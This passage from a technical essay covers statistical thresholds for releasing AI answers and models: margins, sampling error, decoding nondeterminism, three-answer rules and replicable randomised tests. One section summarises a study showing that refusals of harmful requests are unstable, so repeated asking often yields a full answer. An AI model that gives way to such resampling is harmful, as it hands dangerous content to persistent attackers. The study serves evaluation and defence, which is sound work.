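Suppose that α is 0.5, which allows release to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 1.65, and that the probability of harm after release is 0.9%. If the probability without release is 0.8%, release raises the log-odds by 0.12 and the system answers. If the probability without release is 0.01%, release raises the log-odds by 4.5 and the system abstains. A threshold rule based only on the 0.9% would give the same decision in both cases.

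When harm is rare, a change in log-odds is close to a measure of relative increase. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as 0.69, and a rise from 1% to 2% as 0.70, although the second adds 10,000 times as much expected harm. The check therefore allows much smaller absolute increases for rare harms than for common ones. Koessler and colleagues argue for measuring absolute increases instead, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. The cost formula also supports absolute increases if every harm is equally bad, since the damage then depends on how many more harms a release causes. B and L can't determine a single value of α, because the right value also depends on how likely the harm already is.

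The check also assumes that abstaining is the safe choice. If someone asks what to do about an overdose, not answering may be the most dangerous response. Bengio and colleagues say such settings need a separate analysis.

### Many small risks

If 100 independent releases each carry a 0.9% risk, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − 0.991^100 ≈ 60%,

even though every release was below a 1% threshold. If the releases are not independent, the chance could be as low as 0.9%, when a shared flaw causes either all the harms or none, or as high as 90%, when no two harms can happen together.

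Under the cost formula, this does not yet justify withholding anything. With B = 1 and L = 99, each release gains 0.1 units on average, so 100 releases gain 10. But the formula assumes that costs simply add up. Koessler and colleagues report that Dutch nuclear regulators reject that assumption for large accidents and require an accident that would kill ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely.

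Adding up costs also fails when many outputs contribute to a single harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that makes its users more vulnerable over many conversations. Suppose the harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the chatbot never answers, and each reply raises the log-odds by 0.05. With α at 0.1, every reply passes. If the increases add up, 100 replies raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and brings the probability to roughly 1.5%.

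Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the deployment as a whole. It caps how far the log-odds of harm may rise when the system runs with its check in place, compared with a system that never answers. A deployment can exceed this limit even if every answer passes the check and all the estimates are as good as the data allow. Developers have to establish separately, for each harm and each deployment, that the limit is met.

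One option is to divide the total among the answers. If increases in log-odds add up and A_safe is 0.5, a system that gives 100 answers could set α at 0.005. For a million answers, α would have to be 0.0000005, a difference too small for any realistic estimator to detect. Another option is a running budget, from which the system deducts the estimated increase each time it answers. This leaves less of the total unused, but whether a user gets an answer depends on what earlier users asked. Both options require a proven relation between the effects of single answers and the effect of the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues leave establishing that relation to the designers of actual systems.

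The same problem arises whenever someone changes what a threshold covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. When they replaced these with a single limit for all three combined, they set it at 100 in a million. A limit of "1%" for AI is likewise incomplete until the developer says whether it applies to each answer, each model or each year.

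### Safety margins

A developer who trusts an estimate to be calibrated and only wants to minimise expected loss does not need a safety margin. If the threshold is 1% and the estimate is 0.95%, a release is still worth making on average. A margin makes sense if the estimator may be miscalibrated, or if the developer wants to be confident of keeping a promise that the risk is below the threshold.

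Bengio and colleagues set the margin from a bound on the error. If the estimate is within δ of the correct value, then the correct value is below t whenever the estimate is below t − δ. If the bound holds only with probability 1 − β, so does the conclusion. The developer gives up the releases whose estimates fall between t − δ and t, so a looser bound rules out more releases.

In the 0.9% case, the margin of 0.1 percentage points is too small for a test with 2,000 prompts. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, the developer could accept at most 12 harmful answers, which would give an estimate of 0.6% and a margin of 0.4 points. To meet the same standard with an estimate of 0.9%, the test would need roughly 27,000 prompts.

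A margin calculated in this way covers only the errors that the bound describes. In Bengio and colleagues' argument, the "correct value" is the best estimate the available data support, so their margin does not allow for dangers the data don't reveal. Their bound also applies to most queries, not all. A user looking for a harmful answer may search for the exceptions, and Bengio and colleagues exclude such attacks from their guarantee.

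It also matters whether the upper or lower limit of a risk estimate is compared with the threshold. Requiring the upper limit to be below the threshold means the developer needs good evidence of safety before a release, while requiring safeguards only when the lower limit is above it means someone needs good evidence of danger first. Anterola and colleagues use the lower limit for their network-attack test so that the result won't depend on one lucky attempt. But their threshold is zero, and a single success puts the lower limit above zero. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the safeguards in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

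Koessler and colleagues recommend wider margins for more serious and less reversible harms. A developer who has already chosen a large L for the same reason should avoid counting the severity twice when setting the margin.

### Thresholds fitted to a sample

Instead of working from costs, a developer can promise a result, such as "at most 1% of the answers we release are harmful", and look for a threshold that achieves it on past cases. This promise is weaker than it sounds, because a developer could keep it for the 10,000 chatbot requests described earlier by releasing every answer, including the 1,000 risky ones that the cost formula would withhold.

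Fitted thresholds also tend not to meet the promise they were fitted to. Brom and Weigang tested this with a promise that 99% of the answers software acts on without review are correct. They treated 2,000 requests as the whole population, drew a random sample of 1,000, chose a threshold from the sample and checked it against all 2,000. They did this 10,000 times for each of several rules.

The simplest rule, called the point rule, takes the most permissive threshold at which at least 99% of the accepted answers in the sample are correct. Wherever the target made a difference, true accuracy fell below the promised 99% in 39% to 53% of the draws. This happens because the search stops as soon as the sample meets the target, so the true accuracy at that threshold is close to 99% and almost as likely to be below it as above.

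Other rules require a margin. Learn then Test starts from the strictest threshold and relaxes it step by step. At each step it calculates the probability of results this good if the true accuracy were just below the target, and it stops when that probability exceeds 5%. The Beta rule calculates a lower limit for the accuracy at every threshold and chooses the most permissive threshold whose limit reaches 99%, even if a stricter threshold failed. Selection with guaranteed risk searches by repeated halving and uses a stricter limit. The table gives the results in Portuguese for Jev and for a version of Laya trained on similar requests.

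| Rule | Jev: promise broken | Jev: automatic answers per 1,000 | Laya: promise broken | Laya: automatic answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule | 38.6% | 848 | 40.8% | 953 |
| Beta rule | 1.4% | 400 | 2.0% | 879 |
| Learn then Test | 1.4% | 338 | 1.9% | 851 |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | 0.2% | 156 | 0.2% | 776 |

In 147 of 190 such evaluations with different models, languages and tasks, the point rule missed its target in more than the permitted 5% of draws. Learn then Test stayed within the 5% limit in all 190. The Beta rule stayed within it in 183 and clearly exceeded it in one, and the result was uncertain in six. The Beta rule usually allowed more automatic answers than Learn then Test, but it has no general guarantee.

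The difference is clearest with small samples. The Beta rule needs at least 298 accepted answers to support a promise of 99%, even if all of them are correct. With samples of 250, none of the cautious rules found an acceptable threshold, so the software sent everything to a person. The point rule still produced thresholds, but they failed to meet the promise in 50% to 65% of trials.

With the trained Laya, the Beta rule required about 14 more reviews than the point rule for each error it avoided, so the extra caution is worthwhile if avoiding an error is worth more than 14 reviews. With Jev, it required 78 to 92 more reviews per error avoided. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, and about three quarters of its answers have a stated probability of exactly 1.00. No threshold can separate the good answers from the bad ones within that group.

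All these rules assume that future cases resemble the sample. When Brom and Weigang applied the fitted thresholds to about 3,000 new requests from the same collection, the trained Laya's overall accuracy was one percentage point lower, and Learn then Test failed to meet its 99% promise in 30% of the draws. Typing errors had a larger effect. With thresholds chosen on clean text for a 95% promise, the Beta rule met the promise for Jev in every draw on clean English requests, but failed in 75% of the draws when about a tenth of the words contained typing errors. In further tests, where the requests changed over time and the model's accuracy fell, choosing a new threshold for each period met the promise more often than the alternatives, but required freshly labelled cases each time.

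## Why decisions flip near the threshold

A model whose risk is close to the threshold can pass one evaluation and fail the next, even if nobody has made a mistake. This usually happens because of chance differences in which test prompts are selected. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and two equally good estimators can put the same model on opposite sides of the threshold.

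### Sampling error

Suppose that a model's true failure rate is 0.9%. An evaluator runs 1,000 independent tests and releases the model if fewer than 1% of them fail, which means at most 9 failures. The number of failures K has a binomial distribution, so the probability of release is

q = Pr(K ≤ 9) ≈ 59%.

If two honest evaluators each run their own 1,000 tests, the probability that one releases the model and the other withholds it is 2q(1 − q), where q is each evaluator's probability of releasing it. This is about 48%, slightly below the 50% expected if they decided by tossing fair coins.

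| True failure rate | Released after 1,000 tests | Evaluators disagree | Released after 100,000 tests | Evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 6% | Almost always | Almost never |
| 0.9% | 59% | 48% | 99.95% | 0.1% |
| 0.99% | 47% | 50% | 62% | 47% |
| 1.5% | 7% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |

With 100,000 tests, the disagreement over the 0.9% model almost disappears, but the decision on a model with a failure rate of 0.99% is still close to a coin toss. With 1,000 tests, the chance of release is between 5% and 95% for any model whose true failure rate is between about 0.54% and 1.57%. Running a hundred times as many tests makes that range ten times narrower, from 0.95% to 1.05%.

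These flips do little harm on average if the threshold comes from the cost formula, because releasing a model near the threshold is then worth about as much as withholding it. They matter more to an auditor, who may repeat an evaluation, get the opposite decision, and be unable to tell bad luck from cheating. A developer can also exploit them by testing repeatedly and reporting only the best result. A model with a failure rate of 1.5% passes a single test of this kind 7% of the time, but it has about an even chance of passing at least one of ten tests. An auditor therefore needs to know how many evaluations the developer ran.

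The exact number of tests can affect the decision. If a model must fail fewer than 1% of its tests to be released, it can fail at most one of 200 tests, but two of 201. For a model with a true failure rate of 0.9%, the extra test raises the chance of release from 46% to 73%, so a developer should choose the number of tests in advance.

### How much testing a stable label needs

The same arithmetic applies whenever someone turns a measured rate into a label. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, examine the labelling of maths problems used to train language models. Researchers call a problem difficult if the model solves it in at most 10% of attempts. If the model's true chance of solving it is p, then N attempts will earn it the label with probability

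q_N(p) = Pr(K ≤ ⌊0.1N⌋),

where K is the number of correct answers and the brackets mean rounding down.

Chakma and colleagues measure agreement between two rounds of labelling by dividing the number of problems labelled difficult in both rounds by the number labelled difficult in at least one. They predict this agreement by dividing the average of q² over all problems by the average of 2q − q², where q is the probability that a problem is labelled difficult in a single round. For a small language model and 1,023 problems, the predicted agreement is 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 attempts per problem. They project that 0.90 would take 242 and 0.95 would take 2,111.

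The model's predictions, recorded before the evaluations were run, were 0.81 agreement for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87. Other evaluations may need more or fewer attempts, depending on how many cases lie near the threshold. A simpler model that gave every problem the same p reproduced the share of problems labelled difficult, but its predictions of agreement were off by 0.19 to 0.53. The share of cases that a safety check flags therefore doesn't show how stable its verdicts are.

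Most of the instability came from sampling. With 32 attempts per problem, agreement between two evaluations of the same copy of the model was 0.80, only slightly higher than the 0.75 between separately trained copies.

Combining several unstable labels can make decisions less reliable. When Chakma and colleagues used 128 attempts to make one decision per problem, agreement was 0.88. When they split the same attempts into four batches of 32 and required all four to label the problem difficult, agreement fell to 0.79. In the release example, the 0.9% model would pass a single test of 4,000 prompts 73% of the time, but would pass four separate tests of 1,000 only 12% of the time. Requiring four passes in effect lowers the threshold. This may be a sensible precaution, but an outsider who sees only "1%" will underestimate how strict the rule is.

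### Different results from identical inputs

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt because it normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, favouring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Repeated runs often differ even at temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token and the outputs should match exactly.

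Decisions flip near the threshold because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when it adds from left to right, but 101 when it adds the two small numbers first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers handle many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, which may change the rest of the answer. Choosing the most probable token is itself a sharp cut-off, so the choice flips for the same reason a release decision does.

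Higher numerical precision makes a model's outputs more consistent. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The results differed between combinations when the model used 16-bit numbers, but hardly at all when it used 32-bit numbers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a fix that slows the model by less than 4% and makes matching outputs more common, but does not guarantee them.

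In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how such variation affects refusals. He sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. Another AI model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The label changed between runs for 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0, depending on the model, and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

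Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9 of those requests. With Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only 1 of 643 requests. An auditor who finds an unstable verdict should therefore check whether the answer changed or only the judge's label.

Verdicts were least stable on requests where it is unclear what counts as harm. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 80% of its 20 labels agreed. By that standard, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

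Unstable refusals also help attackers, who can ask again. In 454 cases, a model fully answered a harmful request at least once in 20 attempts. For half of these, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average. These cases exclude every request that the models never fully answered, so they don't give a typical success rate. But they do show that a single refusal in a test is weak evidence of how a model will respond to someone who keeps asking.

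Totals are much more stable than individual verdicts because many of the changes cancel out. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 0 changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts but had little effect on the overall results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged setup, in which an AI judge compares pairs of answers, altered 21.2% of the individual results but moved the total score by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The AI judge's figures come from one benchmark and two closely matched models, and classifying harm may be more or less stable than comparing answers. Such changes affect a decision about a whole model only when the total is near the threshold. A decision about a single output depends on one verdict, with no others to offset a change, so the user's result can differ from run to run.

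Developers can remove variation caused by batching. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compared refusals when a server handled the same requests in different batches. A few verdicts changed, more often towards the unsafe answer, although the test found no overall effect and could have detected an effect of 4.7 percentage points. The changes disappeared when the server used calculations that do not depend on the batch. Such calculations make a decision reproducible, but a replication could still lead to a different decision.

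### Stable answers with unstable probabilities

A model can keep giving the same answer while its stated confidence changes. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,273 exam questions with four options each. The models were the type Brom and Weigang tested, which return a choice and a probability for every option. Depending on the model, 92.3% to 100% of the questions got the same answer in all three runs.

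Jev, the commercial model that Brom and Weigang found fairly well calibrated, chose the same answer in all three runs on 98.1% of questions, but the probability it gave for that answer stayed the same on only 45.1%. On average, this probability changed by about 1.5 percentage points between two runs. The answer rarely changed, because one option was usually well ahead of the others.

A decision based on a probability threshold can change even when the model's answer doesn't. Freyer and colleagues give the example of a clinic that accepts answers automatically if their probability is at least 0.90. If a model gives the same answer in two runs, with a probability of 0.89 in the first and 0.91 in the second, the clinic will send the answer for review the first time and accept it the second. A developer who tests only whether the answers repeat will miss this. The relevant test for a release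 decision is how often the estimate crosses the threshold between runs.

Four of the 13 models returned identical answers and identical probabilities in every run. A model this repeatable can still disagree with another that is equally good. One of the four, Luna Decisions, answered 89.1% of the questions correctly, and Jev answered 88.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet Jev was right on 60 questions that Luna Decisions got wrong or failed to answer, and Luna Decisions was right on 70 that Jev got wrong. The choice of model therefore determined whether the answer was right on about one question in ten. With a threshold of 0.90, a clinic would accept 979 answers from Luna Decisions but 877 from Jev.

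Harm checks may disagree at a different rate than was found on exam questions, but calibration alone can't prevent disagreement. Suppose one safety check looks at the topic of a request and another at the user's history. For a chemistry question from a long-standing customer, the first might estimate a 1.5% risk and the second 0.6%. Both can be perfectly calibrated, as the informed and uninformed forecasters were. At a threshold of 1%, the two checks lead to opposite decisions, and rerunning either one will not show which is better for this request.

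### Decisions without a deadline

Even without sampling error or numerical noise, making a sharp decision on a continuous quantity poses another difficulty. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) traces it to a puzzle named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, in which a donkey starves between two equally attractive bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Lamport places the bales at positions 0 and 1 and writes A_t(x) for the donkey's position at time t if it starts at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. He assumes that physical systems are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the starting position makes only a small change in the later one. Then, as x goes from 0 to 1, A_t(x) must pass through every value in between, so for some range of starting positions the donkey is still between the bales at time t. This is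 true however large t is, so there is no time by which the donkey is guaranteed to have chosen.

Lamport concludes that nothing can turn a continuous input into a discrete decision within a fixed time limit. Random disturbances don't change this. They make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but if the ball lands there by accident, a disturbance is as likely to keep it balanced as to knock it off.

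Computer designers met this problem in circuits that must decide whether a signal arrived before or after a clock tick. If the signal arrives almost exactly at the tick, the circuit can get stuck at an intermediate voltage, which some components read as 0 and others as 1. The probability that the circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes the chance of failure negligible. In practice, Lamport's principle means that a few decisions may take far longer than usual.

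An automated check that compares two stored numbers avoids the problem because both numbers are fixed before the comparison starts. People deciding by a deadline may still waver. Lamport describes a driver at a railway crossing who could safely brake or cross by choosing promptly, but who keeps switching between the brake and the accelerator, unable to decide whether there is time to cross before the train.

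An evaluator who keeps testing until the result is clear needs far more tests as the failure rate approaches the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, ruling out a risk that high takes about 27,000 tests when 0.9% of them fail, about 2.7 million when 0.99% fail, and about 270 million when 0.999% fail. If the true rate is exactly 1%, no amount of testing will settle which side of the threshold it is on.

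### Comparing exact numbers

Computers also have trouble comparing an exact estimate with a threshold. Some programs represent real numbers exactly, each as a procedure that supplies approximations as accurate as the user wants. *Computable decision making on the reals and other spaces* (Sherman, Chlipala and colleagues, 2018) starts from a classic result about such programs. If a program accepts every real number, always finishes, and always gives the same yes-or-no answer for the same number, then it must give the same answer for every number.

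Suppose the rule is to release only when the risk is below 1%, and the exact risk is 1%, so the correct decision is to withhold. The program reads better and better approximations of the risk, but each one is also compatible with a risk slightly below 1%. If the program stops after some number of approximations and outputs "withhold", it would also output "withhold" for a slightly lower risk that produced the same approximations, even though the correct decision for that risk is to release. The program can avoid this mistake only by never stopping when the risk is exactly 1%.

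Sherman and colleagues describe two ways to handle this problem. The program can give no answer at the threshold itself, or it can allow a tolerance within which either answer is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points, it can use an approximation accurate to within 0.05 points and compare that with 1%. If the exact risk is 0.98%, one method of approximation might give 0.96%, which leads to release, and another 1.02%, which leads to withholding. With the tolerance, the program always finishes, but its decision depends on the method of approximation.

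Ordinary computers round risks, which avoids the problem that an exact classification may not be computable. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves that any classification of a bounded set of whole numbers is computable, because a program can store the answer for each of the finitely many cases. The same applies to risks rounded to a fixed number of decimal places. But the paper also shows that when the exact classification isn't computable, a program can't in general determine whether the rounded answer matches it.

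When a risk estimate is close to the threshold, the decision can depend on how a program rounds it. Suppose a developer withholds release if the estimated risk is 1% or more. An estimate of 0.996% becomes 1.00% if the program rounds to two decimal places, so the developer withholds. It becomes 0.99% if the program cuts off the extra digits, so the developer releases. The number format can also change the decision. The common 32-bit format stores 1% as about 0.0099999998, and the 64-bit format stores it as slightly more than 0.01. If a program stores a 1% estimate in 32 bits and the 1% threshold in 64 bits, the estimate is below the threshold and the developer releases. If both are in the same format, the developer withholds. The difference in risk is too small to matter, but an auditor who repeats the calculation in another format may reach the opposite decision. The developer's record should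 therefore specify the number format and the rounding method.

### A third answer

A developer can allow a third answer, "not settled", in addition to yes and no. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes this for AI systems that make public claims about serious matters. The system calculates a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u for the quantity in question. It asserts that the quantity reaches the threshold t if ℓ ≥ t, denies it if u < t, and otherwise answers "Undetermined".

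In Jülich's example, a chatbot has to say whether payments to a politician reach $500,000, one of its conditions for calling them serious corruption. The first records put the payments between $300,000 and $800,000, so the chatbot can't yet tell. New records put them between $760,000 and $840,000, so the answer is yes. If the limits are certain and each new range lies within the last, a more precise calculation can never reverse a settled answer. A reversal is possible when the limits are only 95% reliable, and a developer who recalculates them after every batch of tests and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more often than the stated 5%.

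In the 0.9% case, where 18 of 2,000 prompts drew harmful answers, the result is "not settled". With separate 95% confidence limits on each side, a 2,000-prompt test leads to release if there are at most 12 harmful answers, to withholding if there are at least 29, and to "not settled" if there are 13 to 28. The table compares this with the two-answer rule, which releases a model with up to 19 harmful answers.

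| True risk | Released, two-answer rule | Released, three-answer rule | Not settled | Withheld as too risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 98% | 58% | 42% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.9% | 65% | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 1.0% | 47% | 4% | 93% | 3% |
| 1.5% | 2% | Under 0.1% | 40% | 60% |

The three-answer rule makes direct contradictions rare. If two evaluators test the 0.9% model under the two-answer rule, one releases it and the other withholds it about 45% of the time. Under the three-answer rule, the chance that one finds it safe enough and the other finds it too risky is about 0.2%.

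Adding a third answer, "not settled", replaces one boundary with two. A model with a true risk of 0.6% now has nearly even chances of "release" and "not settled", so two evaluators will give it different answers about 49% of the time. Lamport raises this problem for every proposal of this kind, using the example of a driver who plans to stop whenever he can't decide but must still decide whether he can decide. Boche and colleagues similarly point out that if a classifier has to cover a connected range of inputs, an extra class for unknown cases does not make it computable, because the new class has its own boundaries.

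A program can still use "I don't know" as a third answer if that answer may depend on how long the program runs and how the number is described. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a patient who must receive a fixed total dose from two treatments in the shortest time. The solution is to use only the treatment with the higher dose rate. A program that accepts every possible description of the two rates and always answers will be wrong infinitely often. A program with a time limit can avoid all wrong answers by returning "I don't know" when the time runs out. Given enough time, it will solve every case that has a single solution. If the rates are equal, any division of the dose is correct, but the program will never determine that they are equal.

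A release decision still needs a rule for cases where the answer is "not settled". If the developer withholds the model in those cases, the rule is the same as a threshold rule with a safety margin. Decisions still flip, but around a risk of 0.6% rather than 1%. A model at 0.6% is safe enough to release, so the worst result of a flip there is losing the benefit of releasing it. A model with a risk of exactly 1% is released 4% of the time instead of 47%. But the developer also withholds the 0.9% model 91% of the time, although its true risk is below the threshold.

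The harm check that Bengio and colleagues propose also has a default. It replaces a withheld answer with a "no prediction" symbol, which can trigger a safe fallback. A developer who uses one symbol for every withheld answer should still record whether the reason was "too risky" or "not settled", because more testing may resolve an unsettled case, while a model that is clearly too risky needs better safeguards. The distinction also matters to outsiders, who might otherwise take every withheld model as evidence of danger.

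## Randomised rules

A randomised rule leaves part of a release decision to chance. In the mildest version, the developer follows a fixed cut-off and flips a weighted coin only when an estimate lands exactly on it. Under a smooth rule, the probability of release falls gradually as the estimated risk rises, for instance from 1 at 0.5% to 0 at 1.5%. Under a random threshold, a program draws the threshold, say uniformly between 0.5% and 1.5%, and the developer releases if the estimate is below it.

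For one evaluator and one case, the smooth rule and the random threshold are indistinguishable. At an estimate of 0.9%, the smooth rule releases with a probability of 60%, and so does the random threshold, because 60% of draws are above 0.9%. The two rules differ when there is a second case or a second evaluator, because one drawn threshold can be used for both, whereas a smooth rule usually makes a new draw each time.

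Under the cost formula, randomising between releasing and withholding never beats choosing the better option, because its average value lies between the two. With B = 1 and L = 99, the random threshold does slightly worse than a fixed threshold of 1%. The loss is greatest at estimates of 0.75% and 1.25%, where it is 0.0625 units, or about a sixteenth of the value of a safe release. A developer who randomises accepts this loss in exchange for a benefit that the formula leaves out.

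### A coin at the boundary

Suppose a developer wants the chance of releasing a model with a 10% failure rate to be 5%, and can run 50 tests. Such a model fails none of them with probability 0.5%, exactly one with probability 2.9% and exactly two with probability 7.8%. No fixed cut-off gives a 5% chance of release, because allowing at most one failure gives 3.4% and allowing at most two gives 11.2%.

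A weighted coin closes the gap. The developer releases at 0 or 1 failures, withholds at 3 or more, and at exactly 2 releases with probability

γ = (0.05 − Pr(K ≤ 1)) / Pr(K = 2) = (0.05 − 0.0338) / 0.0779 ≈ 0.21,

where K is the number of failures. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, gives the general formula and explains that the resulting test is uniformly most powerful. Here that means that no other rule based on the 50 tests can keep to the 5% limit and release any safer model more often. The gain is modest. A model with a 2% failure rate is released 77% of the time with the coin, and 74% of the time if the developer simply withholds at 2 failures.

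The objection to the coin is that the same evidence can lead to different decisions. If two evaluators see the same 50 results, including 2 failures, and each flips a coin weighted this way, they reach opposite decisions 33% of the time. Geyer calls this weird and says that statisticians learn the theory in graduate school but never use it on real data.

Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, keep the theory of randomised tests but omit the random draw. An evaluator who sees 2 failures just reports "release with probability 0.21", so everyone with the same data reports the same thing. Geyer and Meeden call this a fuzzy decision, and there is a corresponding fuzzy p-value. The ordinary p-value here is the probability that a model with a 10% failure rate would do at least as well as the model under test. For 2 failures it is 11.2%, and the next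 lower value the test could have produced is 3.4%. The fuzzy p-value is spread evenly over the interval between them. About 21% of that interval lies below 5%, which is the release probability. From the same report, an evaluator can see that the model fails at a 3% threshold and passes at a 12% threshold. Software for such reports is still appearing, such as the package for fuzzy confidence intervals described in *FRCI* (2026).

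A developer who reports 0.21 must still either release the model or withhold it, so the proposal is more useful to evaluators who give advice than to those who make the decision. It does help auditors, who can recompute 0.21 from the test results without a random seed.

The coin does very little to make separate evaluations agree. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 3%, and two evaluators each run 50 tests and release the model if they see 0 or 1 failures. They disagree 49% of the time. If they add the coin, they still disagree 45% of the time, even when both use the same coin flip.

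### Two evaluators, one seed

Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, proposed a definition of agreement that makes use of shared randomness. They called the property reproducibility, but they and others have since switched to "replicability". Let A(X; s) be the decision that a rule reaches from data X and seed s. The rule is ρ-replicable if, for every source of data,

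Pr[A(X; s) = A(X′; s)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where X and X′ are independent samples from the same source, and both evaluations use the same seed. The number ρ is therefore the highest chance of disagreement that the definition allows.

No useful rule could meet this standard without the shared seed. However many tests the evaluators run, at some true failure rate each of them releases the model half the time, so they disagree half the time. With a shared random threshold, the failure rate at which they disagree this often varies with the seed, so any given model is near it for only a small share of seeds.

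Suppose two evaluators share a threshold drawn uniformly from 0.5% to 1.5%. They disagree only if the threshold falls between their risk estimates. If the estimates are 0.1 percentage points apart, this happens in at most 10% of draws, because the range is one point wide. If they draw separate thresholds instead, they disagree half the time even when both estimate the risk at exactly 1%.

The next table shows the chance that two evaluators who run their own tests reach opposite decisions. It repeats the earlier figures for a fixed threshold of 1% and adds figures for the shared random threshold.

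| True failure rate | Fixed threshold, 1,000 tests | Shared random threshold, 1,000 tests | Fixed threshold, 100,000 tests | Shared random threshold, 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 13% | Almost never | 1% |
| 0.9% | 48% | 31% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.99% | 50% | 32% | 47% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 13% | 21% | Almost never | 2% |

A random threshold spreads disagreement across a wider range of failure rates. With 100,000 tests, the chance of disagreement stays below 5% whatever the model's true failure rate, while under a fixed threshold of 1% it is still close to 50% for a model with a failure rate of 0.99%. But the random threshold causes more disagreement over models with failure rates well away from 1%, so a developer who expects most models to be in that group gets more agreement from a fixed threshold.

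Agreement between evaluators is also not evidence that their decision was right. For example, a rule that withholds every model is perfectly replicable. Under the shared random threshold, two evaluators who both correctly estimate a model's risk at 1.3% agree to release it in 20% of draws.

### Any replicable test as a random threshold

*On the Structure of Replicable Hypothesis Testers* (Aamand, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) proves that any replicable yes-or-no test, however it uses its random seed, can be replaced without loss by a simpler test with a random threshold. Let f(X) be the probability, over all possible seeds, that the original test releases given the data X. The simpler test draws one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and releases if u ≤ f(X).

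For each set of data, the new test releases with the same probability as the old one, so it makes mistakes equally often. Given two sets of data, X and X′, the new test leads to different decisions only when u falls between f(X) and f(X′), which has probability

|f(X) − f(X′)|.

The new test is at least as replicable as the old one. If the old test releases with probability 0.6 on one set of data and 0.5 on the other, its decisions on the two sets must differ for at least 10% of seeds.

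Two evaluators applying a randomised rule can disagree much less often if they share the same random draw. Suppose one estimates the risk at 0.9% and the other at 1%, and the smooth rule releases with probability 0.6 at the first estimate and 0.5 at the second. If the evaluators draw independently, they disagree half the time. If they share a single draw u, they disagree 10% of the time.

The test compares u with the release probability, not the risk estimate. An auditor who knows only that the estimate was 0.9% and u was 0.31 therefore can't check the decision without the function that turns 0.9% into a release probability of 0.6. In principle the function always exists, but Aamand and colleagues point out that it may be hard to compute. For example, if an AI judge samples its answers at random, an evaluator might have to rerun it many times on the same data to estimate f(X).

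They also prove that a replicable test can be made independent of the order in which results arrive without becoming less accurate or less replicable. The prompt-injection filter's verdicts, by contrast, depended on a request's place in the queue.

### The price in tests

When two evaluators share a threshold drawn uniformly from a range, their disagreement rate is roughly the average gap between their estimates divided by the width of the range. The average gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tests, so halving the disagreement rate takes four times as many tests. For a model with a true failure rate of 1% and a threshold drawn from between 0.5% and 1.5%, two evaluators would need about 12,600 tests each to disagree 10% of the time, and about 1.26 million each to disagree 1% of the time.

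No method avoids this growth if the number of tests is fixed in advance. Impagliazzo and colleagues studied how many tosses it takes to tell a coin that lands heads with probability at least 1/2 + τ from one that lands heads with probability at most 1/2 − τ. An ordinary statistical test with a fixed reliability needs on the order of 1/τ² tosses. They proved that a ρ-replicable test needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²), which is 1/ρ² times as many.

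The average number of tests can be much lower if the evaluator draws the threshold first and then tests only until the estimate is clearly on one side of it. If the true failure rate is 1% and the drawn threshold is 0.6%, one or two thousand tests are usually enough. If the drawn threshold is 0.98%, it may take more than 600,000 tests, but a draw that close is rare. *Replicability in High Dimensional Statistics* (2024) contains an adaptive coin tester that works this way. Aamand and colleagues sharpened the analysis to show that the average number of tests grows in proportion to 1/ρ, although the worst case still grows as 1/ρ².

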